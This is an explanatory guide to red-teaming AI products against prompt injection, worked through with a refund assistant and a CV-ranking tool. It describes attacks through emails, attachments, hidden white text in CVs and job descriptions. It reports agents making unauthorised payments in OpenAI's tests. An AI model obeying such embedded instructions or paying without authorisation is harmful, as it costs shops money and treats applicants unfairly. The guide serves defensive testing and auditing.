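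For a refund attack, a short program can check whether the assistant requested the payment. For the recruiter, it can compare the ranking before and after the change to the CV. Leaks and misleading answers are harder to judge. Many teams use another language model for this, and the choice of judge changes the result. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect attacks, a language model judged 19.6% of attacks successful on average, while a rule-based check found 15.4%. Nasr and colleagues warn that model judges can be fooled, and checked all their attacks by hand. A small team can have a person read every apparent success and a sample of the apparent failures.

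Even when an attack fails, the team should record whether the assistant handled the customer's genuine request, because an attacker who gets no refund may still stop the assistant from answering properly. In INFUSE, the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed fell from 77.5% to 62.6% when the material contained an attack, according to the language-model judge.

The test plan should also define an attempt before testing begins, because the success rate depends on what is counted. Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging. Successes made up 3.2% of all tries but 12.8% of submissions, and a supplier could truthfully quote either figure.

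### What the newest results on models add

Suppliers' figures help a team decide where to begin, and they have improved quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's own automated test, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. On 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's competitions, an attacker had an 8.5% chance of success within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Gray Swan's test, Anthropic's figure fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic describes the later Fable 5.1 as its most robust model yet on this kind of test. The companies may not have used the same attacks, so the figures are better for comparing each company's models over time than for choosing between suppliers.

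A resistance rate of 99.79% means that 0.21% of attacks succeed. If attempts were independent, a fraudster who sent 200 emails would have about a 34% chance of at least one success. A robust model therefore makes it easier for the maker of the shop assistant to meet its pass mark, but the maker still needs to keep the limits in its code and run its own test.

OpenAI also tested whether its models make payments without authorisation in realistic office software. These tests used ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar records, so an unauthorised payment could result from a mistake by the model as well as from a deliberate trick. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of cases. When OpenAI gave it a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rate fell to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 6.8% without the policy and 4.3% with it.

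The older model with a few instructions was almost as safe as the newer model without them. This is encouraging for a small developer, which can't retrain a rented model but can write a confirmation policy in an hour. A rate of 4.3% is still too high for an agent that pays refunds on its own. The tests were deliberately difficult, so the maker would need to run similar cases with its own refund rules to find out how often its product makes such mistakes.

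### What the test costs

The estimates below use illustrative prices and exclude the cost of repairs. An employee costs €500 a day and an outside specialist €1,400. An automated attempt on the rented model costs €0.05, including the program that writes the attack, and the recruiter rents a chip for €3 an hour.

| Test | Shop assistant | Recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 3 staff days and 300 attempts: about €1,500 | 4 staff days and 10 chip-hours: about €2,000 |
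| Standard | 12 staff days and 6,000 attempts: about €6,300 | 14 staff days and 100 chip-hours: about €7,300 |
| External | 12 specialist days, 5 staff days and 6,000 attempts: about €20,000 | 15 specialist days, 6 staff days and 100 chip-hours: about €24,000 |

In the minimal test, the team spends a day on the lists, the pass marks and a simple copy of the product. It then replays 300 varied attacks, and one person who didn't build the product spends a day trying to break it. The recruiter needs an extra day to prepare matching pairs of CVs. The minimal test is enough to find an assistant that obeys any hidden instruction, but not to support a claim that only 0.05% of attacks succeed.

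The standard test adds a faithful copy of the live product, a program that adapts its attacks, and two human testers for three days each. It also includes the ordinary questions and genuine refund claims needed for the pass marks. The 6,000 attempts on the shop assistant cost €300, so cutting their number would save little. The team would do better to save staff time by reusing its invented customers and stored attacks in later tests.

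For the external test, specialists plan and carry out the attacks while employees prepare the copy and explain the product. The recruiter's test takes longer because it needs an expert in hiring discrimination as well as an expert in attacking models. Either company would get more from the specialists by running the minimal test first, so that it doesn't pay a specialist €1,400 a day to find simple attacks such as white text on a white background.

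Neither company could afford to run a public competition. The 2025 event offered $171,800 in prizes, and the later one, run with AI developers and government institutes, offered $40,000. Neither figure includes organising costs. The 2025 prizes came to less than $3 per successful attack, but only because participants found more than 62,000 of them.

The maker of the shop assistant could reasonably start with the minimal test if its customers are small shops, each refund is limited to €20 and staff review the payments daily. It should move to the standard test before raising that limit, and to the external test if a bank wants to use the assistant for larger sums. The recruiter should start with the standard test, even though its tool moves no money, because no limit in the code can cap the harm of a bad ranking.

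## Judging whether enough was done

The person who judges whether a test was adequate usually did not see it. A bank's auditor, a market surveillance authority or a judge has to work from the developer's record, sometimes years later, when the product has changed. The record should show what the testers attacked, how hard they tried and what the developer did about the results.

### What a usable record contains

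The record must identify the version or date of the model, the standing instructions, the filters and the tools that make up the product. It must cover the scope of the testing, including what the team left out, and how the testers' knowledge compared with a real attacker's. It must give attempts and successes as counts, because "99% resistant" could mean the product resisted 99 of 100 attempts or 9,900 of 10,000. It must also include the fix and retest for each failure, the remaining risk, and the name of the person who accepted that risk.

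A short record for the shop assistant might look like this.

| Entry | Invented record |
|---|---|
| Product | Assistant 3.2, rented model dated 4 September 2026, instructions 18, filter 5, refund tool 2.1 |
| Scope | Emails and attachments. Not tested: the shop's dashboard |
| Attacker | A customer with one paid order. Testers also knew the refund rules and the instructions |
| Pass marks | Set on 5 October, before testing |
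| Fixes | A separate model call without access to the refund tool now reads attachments. Code limits order searches to the sender's own orders. The assistant refers unclear claims to staff |
| Old attacks | The 33 that had worked, repeated three times each after the fixes: none worked |
| Remaining risk | An occasional undeserved refund of up to €20, at most €1,000 a day |
| Accepted by | The managing director, 28 October, until 31 January or the next major change |
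| Release | 29 October |

| Result | Pass mark | First test, 12–16 October | New attacks after the fixes, 26–27 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeserved refund, by email text | True rate below 1.7%, with 95% confidence | 4 of 300 | 1 of 300 |
| Undeserved refund, by attachment | The same | 27 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Another customer's order revealed | None in 200 | 2 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Genuine claims paid | At least 95 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 96 of 100 |

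The product missed three of its four pass marks in the first test and met all of them after the fixes. The email result only just passes, since one success in 300 is compatible with a true rate of about 1.6%. Counting emails and attachments separately showed where the problem was, which a combined figure of 31 in 600 would have hidden. The fixes may also have stopped a few genuine customers from getting their automatic refund, though a drop from 98 to 96 could be due to chance.

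An auditor could fairly object that finding no leaks in 200 attempts is weak evidence, because the true leak rate could still be 1.5%. The limit in the code is stronger evidence.

The developer wrote the record, so the auditor should also check some of it against the logs. She could pick five attempts at random and ask for the full text of each, then watch the team repeat one attack that used to work. Buscemi and colleagues distinguish controls, such as procedures and documents, from tests of how a system behaves. Their list of controls includes logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. A written red-teaming policy is only a control, so an auditor who has seen the policy but no logs doesn't yet know whether anyone attacked the product. Annex IV of the AI Act requires signed and dated test reports for high-risk systems.

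### When to test again

A test record describes one version of a product, so the developer should decide in advance which changes require a new test. Woolslayer, in *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, suggests retesting after new model versions, new tools and connectors, major changes to safeguards or policies, and new tasks for agents. He works for HackerOne, which sells this kind of testing and so gains from frequent retests, but each of these changes can give an attacker a new way in or something new to gain. Published attacks and real incidents should also prompt a retest.

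| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | The whole test for a new model, or stored attacks and a day of human testing for a minor update |
| The product gets a new tool or data source | Attacks through the new source, and old attacks aimed at the new tool |
| The developer changes instructions or filters | Stored attacks and genuine claims |
| Someone publishes a relevant attack | That attack, with variations, within days |
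| An attack succeeds in real use | The same attack, variations of it, and a search for the weakness elsewhere in the product |

If the maker lets the assistant read product reviews, anyone who can post a review can write to the assistant, and the October record contains no evidence about attacks made that way. If the assistant also gains the power to change delivery addresses, an attack that used to produce only a strange reply might redirect a parcel. The record expires on 31 January even if the product stays the same, because attackers learn new methods.

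### A rented model that changes without notice

The maker of the shop assistant can't always tell when its model has changed. Suppliers commonly offer a model under a general name, which refers to the newest version, and a dated name, which refers to one version until the supplier retires it. An application that uses the general name can get a different model from one day to the next. The dated name is safer, but the supplier may still change the filters around the model or send certain requests to another model, as Anthropic does with some requests to Claude Fable 5.1. If a change made the assistant easier to trick, nobody at the shop would notice, because the assistant would still answer customers politely.

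The maker can look for such changes by replaying the same attacks regularly. Suppose it sends 200 stored attacks a week, of which one succeeds on average, and investigates whenever five or more succeed. If the attempts are independent, chance alone would trigger an investigation about once in five years. If the success rate rose from 0.5% to 5%, the maker would have a 97% chance of noticing in the first week, but a rise to 1% would trigger an investigation only about one week in 20. At €0.05 an attempt, this costs €10 a week.

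The maker should also log the version the supplier reports with each answer and ask for a contract term requiring the supplier to give notice of model changes, though a small customer may not get one. If the maker added the credit feature, it could ask for this term in the written agreement that Article 25(4) would then require. The European Union's text doesn't mention notice of model changes, but the maker could argue that it can't keep a system compliant without knowing when the model in it has changed.

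An auditor who reviews a product built on a rented model should give extra weight to limits in the code, because a €20 limit, for example, works with any model. The results of 800 attacks may no longer hold if the provider updates the model without notice.

### Signs of a weak test

If the record names a model but no standing instructions, filters or payment tool, the testers probably attacked only the base model. Another sign of this is that they looked for harmful text but never for a wrong payment. Buscemi and colleagues classify red teaming as a check on the final product and the processes around it, so a supplier's results for the model alone would not be enough under their scheme.

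A fixed list of old attacks tends to produce the same result every time. If the maker reports no successes in 300 attempts in January, April and July, the reader should ask for the date of the newest attack and how many attempts testers rewrote after a failure. Stored attacks are good for detecting changes, as in the weekly replay, but they are poor evidence of how well the model resists an attacker who adapts.

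Dates show whether the test could have affected the release. If the managing director approved the release on 20 October and testing began on 26 October, the decision did not depend on the results. A pass mark of 2% is doubtful if the developer recorded it the day after a result of 1.8%. Testing after release is sometimes defensible, for example when criminals are already exploiting a flaw and the developer has a repair ready. The record should then give the reason and include a test done within a few days of release.

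A developer can most easily hide an unrepaired failure by leaving it out of the next report. Numbering the findings makes this harder, because a reader can follow finding 7 from October's report to January's. A developer may be justified in leaving a finding open if someone with authority has accepted the risk for a stated reason and a limited time. A finding marked "low priority" with no name or date is a bad sign, especially in three reports in a row, and can also be used against the developer in court.

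### Automated graders that miscount

Counting refunds, as above, requires no judgement, but grading leaks and harmful answers does, and teams often use another AI model to do it. Recent measurements show that these graders make many mistakes.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders with human judgements on two sets of jailbreak attempts. The best grader, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of the first set and wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes. Graders that gave a single overall verdict did worse. The second set contained 330 answers in which the model had not refused, and human reviewers counted 73 of them as successes. They agreed with only 64.7% of the successes that the JailbreakBench grader counted. The published rates imply that this grader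 counted 85 successes, of which 30 were wrong, and missed 18 real ones. Its total looked plausible only because the missed successes partly offset the false ones. Both sets are in English, and each comes from the developers of one of the graders, so error rates may differ for other products.

Some automated graders miss most successful attacks. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested graders on 596 answers that people had labelled. A classifier trained for the task found 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were harmless. Three small general-purpose models found only 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful answers. A developer using the weakest of these models could report six successful attacks when there had been 100. Gao did not tune the models' instructions, so better wording might have improved their results.

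The choice of grader can change which product looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an experiment on two older models. A rule-based grader put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A grader based on ChatGPT put the rates at 64% and 36%, respectively.

Gao recommends reporting the grader's precision (the share of counted successes that are real) and recall (the share of real successes that it finds), and multiplying the reported success rate by the precision. This correction works only if successes are about as common in the new test as in the sample used to measure the precision. In Gao's data, about 45% of the answers were harmful. If the same classifier, with the same error rates, graded 1,000 attacks on a well-defended product and 10 had succeeded, it would count about 168 successes, of which only about 6% would be real.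 Multiplying by the measured precision of 0.835 would still leave about 140.

A small team can correct its grader's count by reading a sample of the answers. Suppose the grader reports 12 leaks in 1,000 attempts. A person reads all 12 and confirms them, then reads 200 of the other 988 answers and finds five more leaks. That suggests about 25 leaks among the 988, for a total of about 37. The estimate is rough because it depends on five cases, but an auditor should prefer it to the grader's unchecked 1.2%. If the record includes no such check, the reader can't tell whether the figure is too high or too low.

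### Reports from outsiders

Customers and security researchers will find some flaws that the testers missed, and need somewhere to report them. According to Woolslayer, the European standard EN 304 223, which a contract can make binding, requires developers and operators of AI systems to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. For connected devices, the *IoT Reference* from Japan's economy ministry (METI) lists the minimum contents of such a policy: a contact address, how soon the manufacturer will acknowledge a report, and how often it will send updates until it has solved the problem. The same contents would suit an AI product just as well.

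The developer should also use the policy to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and to specify what they may attack. The maker of the shop assistant can offer test accounts with invented customers, but only for tests that its model supplier allows.

When a researcher reports a flaw, the developer acknowledges the report, tries the attack on its test copy of the model and judges how much harm the flaw could do. The same prompt can work once and then fail, so the developer should ask the researcher how often the attack worked and should not close the report after one failed attempt.

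If the cause is in the rented model, the maker passes the report to its supplier and limits the damage in its own code in the meantime. ETSI has published a guide to handling such reports, with advice on flaws in suppliers' products, a procedure for sorting reports and a sample policy that a small firm could adapt. After the repair, the maker adds the attack to its stored list and tells affected customers. It can ask the researcher to wait before publishing. A draft European standard on handling vulnerabilities, as summarised in iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements*, allows a delay until users have installed the fix.

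The useful figures for an auditor are the number of reports received, the time to the first reply and the time to a fix. A developer may have received no reports because its product is secure or because nobody can find where to send them.

### Serious incidents under Article 73

Providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

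The European Union's *Article 73* requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, learned of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, meaning one that harms people's collective interests in several EU countries. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

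The deployer also has to tell the provider immediately. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours in its draft guidance.

For the recruiter, the most likely serious incident is discrimination. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The Commission would require reporting of fundamental rights infringements only if they interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale, but it sets no numerical threshold. A tool that marked down older applicants at 30 employers would probably qualify, but it's less clear whether one that did so at a single employer with 40 applicants would. A single case of an applicant using hidden text to reach a shortlist probably wouldn't qualify, since it needn't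 seriously harm anyone's health, property or fundamental rights.

The guidance covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. So if hiring managers got the tool to exclude women by typing instructions into job descriptions, the recruiter might have to report it.

A test can also reveal a reportable incident. If the recruiter's red team finds age bias in a tool that employers have used for six months, the recruiter should check at once whether applicants lost interviews because of it, since the 15-day reporting period could already be running. The same finding before release would not need to be reported, because no applicant would have been harmed.

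After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft gives the examples of updating software in the components involved, overwriting training data and modifying log files. A firm with a harmful tool would do better to stop using it, save a copy of the model, instructions and logs, inform the authority and then make the repair. The rule could otherwise tempt the firm to leave the tool running. The recruiter can save a copy of the model because it has the weights. A company that rents its model can save only its own part of the system and the version number, and the supplier may have retired that version by the time the authority wants to examine it.

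Reports normally go to a national authority. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the AI Office will receive reports about systems that it alone supervises, but the recruiter's tool is not one of these.

The July 2026 amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but left the start date of Article 73's reporting duty at 2 August 2026. Since Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, the recruiter probably has no duty to report before the classification rules apply on 2 December 2027. The exemption for systems already on sale by then also covers reporting. The Commission was due to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but it is still unfinished. The Commission opened a consultation on a draft that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft's template is already a convenient list of what to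 record after an incident.

The shop assistant is not high-risk, so Article 73 doesn't apply. But if an attacker obtained other customers' order details, the GDPR would require the maker to tell the shop without undue delay. The shop would then have 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

### Internal or independent testers

Employees know the refund rules, can recognise a wrong payment at once and can test every release. On the illustrative prices used earlier, a standard test of the shop assistant costs about €6,300 if the firm's own staff do it and about €20,000 if outsiders do. But employees may share the assumptions of the colleagues who built the product, and in a firm of 12 people they may have built it themselves. They also have a reason to stop looking for faults when a launch date is close.

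Outside specialists have seen other products fail, and they lose less than the developer's own staff by reporting a bad result. But the developer pays them and usually chooses what they may attack, which limits their independence. A developer could also commission two tests and show the bank only the better report. The bank should ask for a list of all tests in the past year and find out who set the scope, whether the testers helped design the safeguards, and whether the developer could edit the report before the bank saw it.

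A cheaper option between the two is for the maker's staff to run the standard test and for a specialist then to spend one day checking the logs and two days attacking the product. At €1,400 a day, the specialist's work adds €4,200, for a total of about €10,500. If the specialist finds nothing serious, the bank has some outside confirmation of the staff's work. If the specialist finds an attack in two days that the staff missed in 12, the bank has good reason to insist on the full external test.

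For a small shop with a €20 limit and a daily check of refunds, an internal test with a complete record is probably enough. The recruiter has more reason to pay for outside help, because its staff chose the fine-tuning examples and may not notice a bias they share. A specialist in hiring discrimination would be more useful to it than a second expert in prompt injection. An independent report is also limited by its scope. If the outsiders never submitted a doctored CV, an employer would learn more about that risk from a test in which two employees submitted 1,500 and kept the logs.
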